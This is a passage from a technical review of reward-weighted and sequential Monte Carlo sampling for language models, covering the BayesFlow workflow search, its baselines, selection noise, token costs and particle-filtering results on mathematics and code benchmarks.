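
| Resampling method | Lineages left, of 16 | Distinct outputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
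| Independent draws | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| Independent draws with floor | 6.3 | 8.8 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin with floor | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |

Systematic resampling preserved one more lineage than independent draws but did not improve coverage, so extra lineages do not always include a correct answer. The full method raised coverage by 1.8 to 25.6 points in all 12 settings, which spanned two models, four benchmarks and two kinds of weight. When a reward model chose the final answer, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 settings, but six of the 12 differences were within the statistical uncertainty. The main comparison shows that the method loses less variety than ordinary resampling. It does not show that the method is better than no resampling, because it omits 16 independent samples,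 which would keep all 16 lineages.

The floor shifts the target towards prefixes with low weights. With 16 particles, it could move up to 48% of the weight at one resampling point, but on GSM8K the particles at the floor held only 5.7% of the weight on average. A sampler that follows the target less closely can still solve more problems. In mathematics tests by Golowich and colleagues, process reward models that were further from the exact values, as measured in their theory, often gave higher accuracy.

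### Counting different programs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure variety by grouping programs that give the same outputs on fixed test inputs, as Chan and Cotterell do. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a value for every input. The basic score is the number of distinct valid behaviours divided by the number of programs generated. To allow many valid behaviours, they removed the goal from 108 competitive programming problems, leaving only a description of the input.

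When a task has only one right output for each input, as ordinary tasks often do, all correct programs behave identically and only their structure can distinguish them. To compare structure, Shypula and colleagues parse each program into a syntax tree, replace its variable names with standard ones, and count distinct fragments of the tree. The method can tell a loop from a recursive function, but it also counts trivial rearrangements as differences.

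*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) instead groups programs by which tests they pass and fail. This suits the paper's purpose because a backup program is most useful when it fails on different inputs from the main one. But the grouping is coarser, because two programs that fail the same tests with different wrong answers go in the same group.

Measured variety can rise simply because more programs are valid. Suppose one model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are valid, with 15 different behaviours, and another writes 100, of which 80 are valid, with 40 different behaviours. If the score is the number of different behaviours divided by the number of programs written, the second model scores 0.40 and the first 0.15, although the second model's valid programs repeat each other more. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on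 human preferences, whose valid programs were less varied but so much more numerous that the overall score was higher.

Shypula and colleagues also use the share of program pairs that differ, which depends less on the number of programs. They count a valid program and a broken one as different, so a set of five identical valid programs and five broken ones scores 25/45, or 0.56, although it contains only one useful behaviour.

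### At least one success in L attempts

Coverage is easier to measure, because it needs only a test of correctness. The evaluation of BayesFlow uses a measure of this kind, called Best@L. If each of L independent programs succeeds with probability m, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-m)^L$$

With ten attempts, doubling m from 0.1 to 0.2 raises this chance from 65% to 89%. The model could double m by writing the same correct program twice as often, so higher coverage alone doesn't show that its programs have become more varied.

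Coverage, the fraction of runs with at least one correct particle, is more informative when compared with the particles' average success rate. If each of eight particles is correct 25% of the time on a task, coverage would be 90% if the particles were independent, but only 25% if they were all copies of one program. Coverage well below 90% shows that the particles tend to fail together. This comparison requires repeated runs on the same task, because an average over easy and hard tasks can hide the difference.

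The diffusion-model experiments contain a rougher comparison of this kind. On HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, lineage-preserving SMC raised Dream-7B's coverage from 49.4% to 75.0%, but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 45.7% to 47.0%. A general improvement in quality would probably have helped the vote more, so most of the gain in coverage seems to come from variety. However, coverage does not measure variety among correct programs, because a task counts as solved if at least one sampled program is correct.

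## Agent workflows as a test case: BayesFlow

Agent workflows suit reward-weighted sampling because one workflow can answer many questions, so every later use benefits from the computation used to find a good one. Yuan and colleagues report that BayesFlow's workflows beat those of three earlier systems on average. But BayesFlow also edits workflows and selects the best one found, and the published experiments do not separate the effects of sampling, editing and selection.

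### What a workflow contains

Each BayesFlow workflow is a Python class with a function that takes a problem and returns an answer. One language model, the optimiser, writes this code, and another, the executor, answers the calls the code makes when it runs. The code can use two helper functions. The first sends the executor a prompt, along with a role such as "math teacher", a temperature and the number of responses wanted. The second, available only for coding tasks with public tests, runs a candidate solution on those tests and returns any errors. Some earlier systems supply ready-made components for voting or revision, but BayesFlow's optimiser writes that logic itself.

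The published workflow for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, has four steps. The executor writes two plans, writes two solutions that follow them, compares the solutions, and puts the answer in the required LaTeX format. The workflow for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, writes two candidate functions and runs the public tests. If neither passes, it always repairs the first candidate, although a comment in the code refers to fixing "the best solution". It then tests the repaired function and makes one last attempt using the earlier test results.

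### How BayesFlow builds workflows

Each round begins with the extension and look-ahead scoring described earlier. With one rollout per prefix, a prefix's weight is $e^R$, where R is the validation accuracy of its completion.

The refiner then edits complete workflows. It samples one of the three with the highest validation scores, with probability proportional to $e^{10R}$. The optimiser makes one substantial change to it, guided by written criticism. BayesFlow scores the edited workflow and adds it to the pool before the next edit, so later edits can build on successful ones. At the end of the round, BayesFlow cuts the edited workflows back to the current prefix length and draws the next set of prefixes from the sampled and edited candidates together, in proportion to their weights.

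The main experiments use these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Tilt strength, λ | 1 |
| Rollouts per prefix, K | 1 |
| Prefixes per round, N | 10 |
| Refined workflows per round, M | 10 |
| Maximum number of rounds, T | 5 |
| Optimiser temperature | 0 |
| Validation runs per workflow | 1 |

A full run scores up to 100 complete workflows, half of them edited. On MATH, results improved through all five rounds, while three rounds were usually enough on the other benchmarks. BayesFlow keeps every complete workflow and returns the one with the highest validation score.

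### How this differs from sampling the target

BayesFlow returns the highest-scoring workflow in its pool, not a draw from q. Once the pool exists, this choice does not depend on λ. The tilt affects only which prefixes survive, and at λ = 1 it does so weakly. Ten draws from twenty candidates with nearly equal weights keep about eight of them, chosen almost at random. The published algorithm counts early promise more than once, which somewhat strengthens the preference for promising prefixes.

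The refiner is 7.4 times as likely to start from a workflow that scores 80% as from one that scores 60%, compared with a factor of only 1.22 in the resampling. Edited workflows also come from a different distribution than the prior. Correcting their weights would require the probability of reaching each workflow through any chain of edits, which is intractable. The algorithm gives them the weight $e^R$ without this correction.

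The optimiser's temperature of 0 is a more basic problem. At that setting, a language model always picks its most probable next token, so the prior puts all its probability on one workflow. Reweighting by a reward cannot change such a distribution, so q equals the prior at every λ. All ten prefixes should then be identical, as should their completions.

Hosted models are not perfectly deterministic, so some variation probably remained. Yuan and colleagues plot a spread of validation scores within each round but do not explain where it came from. The spread may not reflect differences between workflows, because the published workflows call the executor at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7, so the same workflow can score differently on two runs. If the optimiser's variation came only from small numerical differences between calls, the sampler explored a much narrower set of workflows than the model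 could write.

### ADAS, AFlow and MaAS

The three rival systems are not designed to sample from the target q. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, usually called ADAS after the paper's title. A language model writes a new agent in code, reviews it twice for novelty and tests it on validation data. The agent then joins an archive, which the model reads before writing the next one. On the ARC puzzles, the third design generated several lines of reasoning, refined them and combined the best answers, a pattern that many later designs reused. The discovered agents scored 13.6 points higher than hand-designed agents on DROP, a reading benchmark, and 14.4 points higher on multilingual mathematics.

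*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the archive with a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. AFlow picks a workflow, has a model make one change, and runs the result five times on the validation data. It records whether the change helped, so later edits of the same workflow can avoid earlier failures. In one search on GSM8K, for example, a review step that rewrote answers without further reasoning lowered accuracy. AFlow picks workflows using a mix of uniform probabilities and weights based on an exponential of the score, much like an exponential tilt. However, it uses these weights only to choose what to edit next, and still searches for a single best workflow.

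MaAS, from *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025), builds a separate workflow for each question. A controller samples operations layer by layer and can stop early. This controller must be trained on data, whereas ADAS, AFlow and BayesFlow leave their models unchanged.

### The main results

Yuan and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimiser, with either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the executor. They ran each experiment three times and tested each chosen workflow five times on separate test data. These are the average scores:

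| Benchmark | Chain of thought | ADAS | MaAS | AFlow | BayesFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 43.2 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| HotpotQA, questions across several articles | 45.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 81.5 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 77.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
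| GPQA, graduate-level science | 65.6 | 64.0 | 55.2 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.0 | 73.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| Average, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 63.4 |

Half of BayesFlow's 4.6-point average lead over AFlow with Claude comes from HotpotQA, where AFlow sometimes failed to produce an effective workflow. AFlow's scores there had a standard deviation of 18.4 points. If one run out of three failed and the other two scored alike, those two would have scored between 74 and 77, depending on the formula for the standard deviation, compared with 77.5 for BayesFlow. Failed searches are a disadvantage, but a user could detect one on the validation data and run the search again. Averaged over the other benchmarks, BayesFlow's lead is 2.8 points.

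The strongest evidence for BayesFlow comes from MATH, where its 9.3-point lead is about 3.7 standard errors, given the variation between runs. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, AFlow scored half a point higher than BayesFlow.

With Qwen, BayesFlow had the highest score on five benchmarks and tied with chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. Its largest lead over AFlow was 8.7 points on DROP. The next-best method on DROP was ADAS, which BayesFlow led by 3.5 points. Its average lead over the best alternative on each benchmark was 1.7 points.

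### Weak baselines

Yuan and colleagues also report a gain of up to 65 points over direct prompting. This matches the result on GSM8K with Qwen, where direct prompting scored 24.7 and BayesFlow scored 90.6. But chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before answering, also scored 90.6. The gain therefore comes from writing out the reasoning, or from getting the model to put its answer in a readable format, and not from searching for a workflow.

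Format problems may affect other baselines too. With Claude, chain-of-thought prompting scored 77.4 on MMLU-Pro, but taking the most common of three such answers scored 24.3. On DROP, the scores were 81.5 and 49.9. Majority voting should not normally lower scores that much, so the likely cause is a difference in prompts or in how the software extracted the answers. Several published BayesFlow workflows include a step just for formatting the answer, which may account for part of their advantage over prompting.

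A comparison with the original AFlow results raises the same concern. Zhang and colleagues reported 83.4 on MBPP using GPT-4o-mini. Yuan and colleagues, using the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured 75.5 for AFlow and 85.0 for BayesFlow. On MATH problems chosen by the same rule, direct prompting scored 48.6 with GPT-4o-mini in the AFlow experiments and 40.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the BayesFlow experiments. Neither comparison is exact, since the prompts and test splits may differ. Still, BayesFlow's 9.5-point lead on MBPP would shrink to 1.6 points against the original AFlow score.

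The workflows also use more computation per question than simple prompting. The published GPQA workflow samples ten responses per question from the executor, while the voting baseline uses three. BayesFlow beat that baseline by 3.4 points on GPQA, but a fairer comparison would give each method ten responses.

### Choosing by noisy validation scores

A workflow with a true accuracy of 70% will not score exactly 70% on 200 validation examples. The standard error is

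$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 equally good workflows would thus appear to be about 8 points better than it is. For MATH, a fifth of the 617 problems leaves about 123 for validation, and the figure rises to about 10 points.

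The real error is probably smaller, because all workflows are scored on the same examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the correlation between two workflows' scores is 0.5, the best of 100 looks about 6 points better than the pool average. The scores in the results table do not contain this error, because they come from separate test data. Noise can still make BayesFlow return a worse workflow than the best one it found.

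In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite an instruction and keep it if its score improves. With 16 selection examples, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on new ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, an established prompt optimiser. With 16 validation examples, its reported gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

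BayesFlow's validation sets are closer to the larger size, so an overstatement of a few points seems likely. Hu and Tang tested instructions, not workflows, and found that a larger selection set led to a better result on question classification but not on GSM8K. They also found that, after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they replaced. If edits to workflows are similar, the refiner depends heavily on selection to discard edits that don't help.

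Selection can still be useful when the scores are noisy. Suppose that workflows differ in true accuracy with standard deviation s, and that independent noise with standard deviation e affects their scores. For normally distributed values, Hu and Tang's model gives the average gain from picking the top scorer as

$$\text{real gain} = \kappa\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{apparent gain} = \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

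Here κ is the expected highest value among that many standard normal draws, about 2.5 for 100 candidates. If s is 3 points and e is 3.2 points, picking the best of 100 appears to gain 11 points but actually gains about 5. Under the same assumptions, the tilt at λ = 1 adds about 0.09 points, so most of BayesFlow's improvement over an average sampled workflow probably comes from selection and editing.

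AFlow and BayesFlow also divide their validation budgets differently. AFlow runs 20 workflows five times each, and BayesFlow runs up to 100 once each, so both make about 100 passes through the data. Repeated runs reduce the executor's randomness but not the error from having too few examples. In the calculation above, choosing among AFlow's 20 workflows gives a real gain of 3.8 to 5.1 points, depending on how much of the noise comes from the executor. BayesFlow's allocation could therefore be up to 1.3 points better, even if both systems draw from equally good workflows.

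### Token costs

Yuan and colleagues compared the tokens used during the search in four settings, with Qwen as the executor:

| Benchmark and optimiser | AFlow input / output | BayesFlow input / output | AFlow score | BayesFlow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6m / 10.1m | 5.3m / 6.6m | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| DROP, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2m / 15.9m | 14.5m / 3.6m | 73.5 | 78.0 |
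| MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63.2m / 7.1m | 45.6m / 32.4m | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| DROP, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114.2m / 19.7m | 26.6m / 9.4m | 75.5 | 76.5 |

BayesFlow scored higher than AFlow in every setting. Assuming an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a common ratio, BayesFlow was 2.3 to 4.8 times cheaper in three settings but cost about twice as much on MMLU-Pro with Sonnet 3.7.

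Yuan and colleagues label these totals as optimiser tokens, but they look too large for that. Each of AFlow's 20 rounds on DROP with Sonnet 3.7 would need 5.7 million input tokens, far more than the optimiser can read in one call. The totals probably include the tokens used to run the workflows on validation data. If so, they combine tokens from two different models, and the price comparison is only rough.

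Yuan and colleagues attribute the savings partly to BayesFlow scoring each workflow once instead of five times. But BayesFlow also scores up to five times as many workflows, so this cannot account for a large difference over a full run. Simpler workflows, which they also mention, are a more likely cause. Stopping after fewer rounds would save tokens too.

A single AFlow search cost about $44 in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). Whether such a search is worthwhile depends on how often someone uses the resulting workflow. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) calculated how many questions it would take for automatically designed agents to become cheaper per correct answer than the hand-designed ones they started from. It took about 15,000 questions on two of four benchmarks and never happened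 on the other two, because the designed agents there cost more to run and were not accurate enough to compensate.

### More sampling, less editing

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of prefixes while keeping the total number of new workflows per round at 20. More prefixes therefore meant fewer edits:

| Benchmark | 5 prefixes, 15 edits | 10 prefixes, 10 edits | 15 prefixes, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
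| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| MATH | 70.4 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| HotpotQA | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| DROP | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.8 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| GPQA | 69.7 | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| Average | 81.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that BayesFlow is robust to this setting. The averages would also be flat if the source of the candidates hardly mattered, as long as the system generated enough of them and kept the best. The experiment omits the two most informative cases, 20 edits with no sampling and 20 sampled workflows with no editing. It also does not vary K, the number of rollouts per prefix.

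In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues turned the refiner off and tracked validation accuracy for three rounds. The mean rose in every round or nearly every round, with the largest increase between the first two. They attribute this to the early removal of poor workflows, which is plausible if some workflows fail completely. Suppose that a fifth of the first steps always lead to workflows that score zero, and the rest always lead to 80% accuracy. One resampling at λ = 1 would then raise the mean from 64% to about 72%. If accuracy instead had the 10-point standard deviation considered earlier, resampling would add only about one point.

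The experiment has no control in which prefixes survive at random. In exact sampling, adding steps without using the reward leaves the mean score unchanged, but in practice a model may write different code when it completes a partial workflow in a separate call than when it writes the whole workflow at once. That difference alone could raise or lower the mean. Random survival would also reduce the number of lineages, so the narrower range of scores that Yuan and colleagues saw on MMLU-Pro could arise without any useful look-ahead. They report only validation scores, so the test accuracy of BayesFlow without its refiner is unknown.

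### Using several workflows together

To test whether BayesFlow produces a varied set, Yuan and colleagues took the top L workflows from each system and ran them on 100 MATH problems. They kept the workflows fixed but replaced the executor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best@L is the share of problems that at least one workflow solved. Each cell gives BayesFlow's score first, then AFlow's:

| L | Majority vote | Mean accuracy | Best@L |
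|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 / 45 | 74 / 45 | 74 / 45 |
| 2 | 74 / 45 | 72.5 / 27 | 80 / 46 |
| 4 | 74 / 46 | 74 / 30.75 | 85 / 65 |
| 8 | 78 / 69 | 70.88 / 47.12 | 86 / 81 |

The means show that AFlow's ranking did not carry over to the new executor. Its top workflow scored 45%, so a mean of 27% for the top two implies that the second scored only 9%. The workflows ranked fifth to eighth averaged about 63%, twice the average of the top four. AFlow had useful workflows but ranked them below weaker ones, which inflates BayesFlow's lead for small L. At L = 8, the lead in Best@L is 5 points, and each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

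BayesFlow's workflows were clearly better on average, but the table does not show that they were more varied. With eight workflows, Best@L exceeded mean accuracy by 15 points for BayesFlow and 34 points for AFlow. AFlow had more room to improve, so its larger gain does not establish that AFlow's workflows were more varied either. Running BayesFlow's top workflow eight times would be a useful control. The executor is random, so the same workflow would solve some problems on only some runs, and Best@8 would probably exceed single-run accuracy without any variety in the code.

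### How to isolate the effect of sampling

An experiment could separate the parts of BayesFlow by giving each of these methods the same number of validation runs:

1. Write 100 complete workflows independently and return the highest scorer.
2. Build workflows step by step, with prefixes surviving at random, and return the highest scorer.
3. Do the same with reward-weighted resampling.
4. Start from one complete workflow and use only the refiner.

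The optimiser's temperature would have to be above 0. Comparing random and weighted resampling would isolate the effect of weighting prefixes by reward. A comparison with the independent workflows would show whether building in steps helps. Each comparison should use fresh test data and include both the returned workflow and the average workflow in the pool. Otherwise, selection could hide a difference between the samplers.

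Such an experiment would need a wider range of λ. If weighted resampling at λ = 1 raised accuracy by one point, and individual runs varied with a standard deviation of two points, detecting the difference reliably would take about 60 runs per method. At λ = 20, a prefix whose rollout scored 80% would have 55 times the weight of one whose rollout scored 60%, so the effect should be easier to see. Noise in the validation scores would also matter much more, and one rollout per prefix might not be enough.

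El and colleagues have already run a related comparison on ADAS. In one version, the model read every agent it had previously designed. In another, it read only the seven agents in the starting library, so it generated new designs independently. A third version showed it the seven best agents so far. The agent with the highest training score in each search had these average test scores over four benchmarks:

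| Agents shown to the model | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None (best agent in the starting library) | 49.0 |
| All previous agents | 52.2 |
| Starting library only | 55.9 |
| Seven best agents so far | 55.2 |

Generating designs independently and then selecting among them beat the original ADAS and did about as well as the evolutionary version. The independent designs also solved the most training questions when El and colleagues counted a question as solved if any agent answered it correctly. These results come from only three runs per method, but they make independent sampling an important missing baseline for BayesFlow, because beating ADAS does not show that a system also beats independent sampling.

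### Later systems

Yuan and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, dated 29 January 2026, in which they promised to release their code. There appears to be no independent replication. *MoFlow* (2026), which generates workflows for several objectives at once, and *Global Optimization and Inference-Time Region Grafting for Agentic Workflows* (2026) both cite BayesFlow.

*FlowMAS* (2026) is the closest to BayesFlow in approach. It also aims to sample from a distribution over workflows, but it learns to do so in advance, using a generative flow network, a model trained to produce each design with probability proportional to its reward. Averaged over three executors, it scored 6.12 points above existing automated methods. The two-level search in *HierFlow* (2026) beat six automated systems, which did not include BayesFlow. MaAS averaged 77.4 and AFlow 77.0 in that comparison,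 whereas MaAS was 3.6 points behind AFlow in the BayesFlow experiments with Claude. Because the benchmarks and models differ, the published averages cannot be used to rank BayesFlow against these newer systems.

Other studies examine how much structure a workflow needs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, ask whether each question requires its own workflow, as in MaAS, and report cutting total token use by up to 83%. BayesFlow already uses one workflow for a whole benchmark. *EvoMAS* (2026) allows more flexible systems, in which agents can use tools repeatedly and communicate with each other. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, these systems scored 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than AFlow's fixed workflows across three models, while AFlow beat a single agent by only 1.3 to 3.0 points. BayesFlow also writes fixed workflows, so better sampling alone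 would not overcome that limit.

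## What extra computation buys in code and reasoning

Experiments on code and mathematics separate the effects of sampling and selection better than the workflow experiments, because several of them fix the model, the reward and the number of candidates. In most of them, resampling unfinished answers works better than choosing among independent ones. The size of the advantage depends on which computation the researchers count and whether the user wants one correct answer or a sample faithful to the target distribution.

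### Counting the cost

A sampler generates tokens for its particles, generates more for any rollouts, calls the reward, and leaves processors idle while particles wait for each other at resampling points. The work per token grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model that processes it, so the computation is about

$$C = P\,(G_{\text{particles}} + G_{\text{rollouts}}) + P_R\,G_R$$

$P$ is the size of the generating model in billions of parameters, and the first two $G$ terms are the numbers of tokens it generates. $P_R$ is the size of the reward model, and $G_R$ is the number of tokens it processes. Test runs and waiting time must be counted separately.

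Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters generates a 640-token answer in ten blocks, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores it. Best-of-N scores only the finished answer, so C = 640 + 7 × 640 = 5,120. A particle sampler scores the answer after every block. If the reward model caches its computation for each prefix, it processes every token once and C stays the same. If it reprocesses the whole prefix each time, it processes 3,520 tokens and C rises to 25,280, or 4.9 times as much. Two full rollouts from every unfinished prefix would also multiply the number of generated tokens by ten.

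Waiting for the slowest particle before resampling adds time even when it adds no computation. Suppose eight particles take ten steps each, and every step lasts either one second or three with equal probability. If the particles run independently, the slowest finishes after about 24 seconds on average. With resampling after every step, nearly every round lasts three seconds, so the run takes about 30 seconds.

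Most studies report only the number of particles or complete answers, which leaves out everything except the first G term.

### Particle filtering with a process reward model

Puri and colleagues applied particle filtering to mathematics with four small models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. At each step, the filter scores every partial answer, or particle, and draws the next set in proportion to the exponential of the score. The baselines use the same reward model. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of matching answers, and DVTS is a tree search that explores separate branches in parallel. Each method was allowed 64 answers per problem, except in the first column, which uses a single answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

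| Model | One answer | Best-of-N | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The filter also led on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, and the filter beat DVTS by one problem with three of the models and by two with the fourth.

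The comparison with DVTS is roughly fair in terms of compute, since both methods generate about the same number of tokens and score every step. Puri and colleagues report that the filter scales 4 to 16 times faster than DVTS. To match the filter's result with eight answers, DVTS needed 32 answers with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B.

The comparison with best-of-N is less certain. When the filter stores its earlier work on each prefix, generation takes the same compute as 64 complete answers, but Puri and colleagues warn that the reward model often adds high latency. If the reward model rereads every prefix, as in the example above, best-of-N with the 1-billion-parameter model could score about 316 answers using the same compute as 64 filtered ones.

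The filter does not quite sample from the distribution that Puri and colleagues define. They treat each score as the probability that a step is acceptable, so prefixes with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 should have weights in the ratio 99 to 1. The published algorithm instead weights prefixes by the exponential of their scores, which gives a ratio of 2.7 to 1. The smaller ratio may protect good prefixes from errors in the reward model, but it also means the results are evidence for a resampling search rather than for accurate sampling from the defined distribution.

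Splitting the particles into smaller groups made little difference in one case and helped in another. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four rounds of 16 particles, with one finished answer carried from each round into the next, solved 87.2% of problems, one problem more than a single round of 64. On a 100-problem subset with Llama-3.2-1B, several parallel filters of 16 particles scaled better than one large filter.

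### A gain on most problems

Because an average can hide losses on many individual problems, Golowich and colleagues also compared SMC and best-of-N problem by problem on MATH500. They ran each method 100 times on every problem, with 32 particles or answers per run. Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the same 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar.

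Both methods finish by returning the answer with the highest score, so the experiment isolates the benefit of redirecting computation during generation, though it does not hold the number of reward calls equal. Calls to the reward model were the main bottleneck, so Golowich and colleagues limited them on MATH500 by using blocks of 64 tokens. They also cut each block back to its last line break, full stop or similar mark, because the reward model scored text unreliably when it stopped mid-expression.

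### Better sampling without better answers

For mathematics problems, the correct target distribution is unknown, so Golowich and colleagues built a task with a target distribution they could sample from directly. The prior is a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, responding to one prompt, and the target is the same model responding to another. The exact value of a prefix is its probability under the target's prompt divided by its probability under the prior's prompt, which is easy to compute.

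In the first experiment, the two prompts were identical, so a perfect sampler would have left the model's output unchanged. The prompt asked for a short story, such as one about a dragon negotiating peace. Golowich and colleagues then distorted the values in 50 ways, each favouring a particular style, such as a news article. Each distortion faded to zero by the last of 64 tokens. They ran SMC 200 times with each set of values, using 32 particles per run.

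The sampling error was measured by comparing the average log probabilities of tokens in SMC's stories with those in stories from the target. The error was larger when the distorted values moved the intermediate distribution further from the correct one (correlation 0.81). Tests with other prompts gave similar results.

A second experiment used exact values and 50 different target prompts. The error grew with the divergence between the target and the prior, as the theory predicts. In a third experiment, the error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128. SMC had a lower error than both best-of-N and a method that builds one answer at a time from the same values. These experiments test only some features of the distribution, since two very different sets of stories can have the same average log probabilities. Golowich and colleagues say that 32 particles are too few for the full distributions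 to be close.

The pattern did not hold in mathematics. On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues sharpened or flattened the reward model's scores and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. Values further from the exact ones often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also some good approaches that belong in the target.

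The target explains why this can happen. It contains only correct answers, so a sampler within total variation distance d of it must be correct with probability at least 1 − d. The reverse does not hold. Suppose two approaches each account for half of the correct solutions, and sharp scores leave the second with 0.1% of the intermediate probability. The chi-squared divergence is then

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.001} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.999} - 1 \approx 249$$

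Yet every answer the sampler returns could be correct, so someone who needed only one answer would not care that the theory's guarantee was very weak here.

Accuracy on mathematics problems therefore measures how well SMC searches for correct answers. It is weak evidence that the weights can be trusted as probabilities, or that the final set of samples represents the different ways to solve a problem. Checking either property requires comparing the samples and weights with the target distribution, and a setting that maximises accuracy may fail that test.

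### Checking code while the model writes it

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tests SMC with ten particles on four tasks. If the task has a grammar, it is used to block invalid tokens as the model writes. A slower check of the partial output then changes the particle's weight. The weights also correct for the distortion caused by blocking tokens.

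| Task | Model | Slower check | Model alone | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | run the complete statements and look for errors | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | confirm that each column belongs to a queried table | 0.531 | 0.620 |
| Goals for a planning problem | Llama 3.1 8B | simulate the plan and compare its outcome | 0.063 | 0.419 |
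| Drug-like molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | confirm that the partial formula is valid | 0.132 | 0.577 |

The first three scores are accuracies, and the last measures drug-likeness. Each is a weighted average over all the particles, not just the score of the best one.

Much of the improvement comes from the checks, which would also help a method that applied them only to finished outputs. Comparing SMC with importance sampling under the same checks shows the effect of resampling more clearly. On every task except planning, SMC with five particles did as well as importance sampling with 50, or better, while generating a tenth as many tokens. That reduction is large enough to offset a good deal of checking, and the slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The advantage in waiting time is smaller, because a processor can generate 50 outputs in parallel in much less than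 ten times the time it needs for five.

Loula and colleagues also report that small models with SMC beat models more than eight times larger on three of the tasks. This saves memory more than computation, because ten particles from an 8-billion-parameter model take about as much arithmetic as one output of the same length from an 80-billion-parameter model.

Loula and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on one representative problem per task. The algorithms that scored well overall tended to approximate the target distribution more closely. Resampling on the molecule task was an exception, since it raised scores without measurably improving the approximation. These findings are consistent with the mathematics result, because Loula and colleagues kept the target fixed and removed parts of the algorithm, whereas Golowich and colleagues varied the values.

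An answer's total weight under SMC correlated much more strongly with its score for database queries (0.81) than for Python (0.37). A program can run without errors and still compute the wrong result, so a high weight on the Python task is weak evidence of correctness.

### Look-ahead with unit tests

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, at LinkedIn, report the highest scores in this group of studies on HumanEval, the set of Python tasks. They used 16 particles, and two rollouts for each look-ahead estimate. For mathematics, a process reward model scored blocks of 512 tokens. For the 164 HumanEval tasks, the reward came from running unit tests after blocks of 64 tokens, with a smaller reward for valid syntax. Each cell gives the MATH500 score first, then HumanEval:

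| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 49.8 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 32.9 | 36.2 / 41.5 |
| Best-of-N by model probability | 65.0 / 60.9 | 68.4 / 51.2 | 42.0 / 43.3 |
| SMC with the reward | 71.0 / 78.7 | 75.6 / 75.0 | 51.6 / 62.8 |
| SMC with look-ahead and revision | 79.0 / 87.8 | 78.2 / 85.4 | 60.4 / 78.1 |
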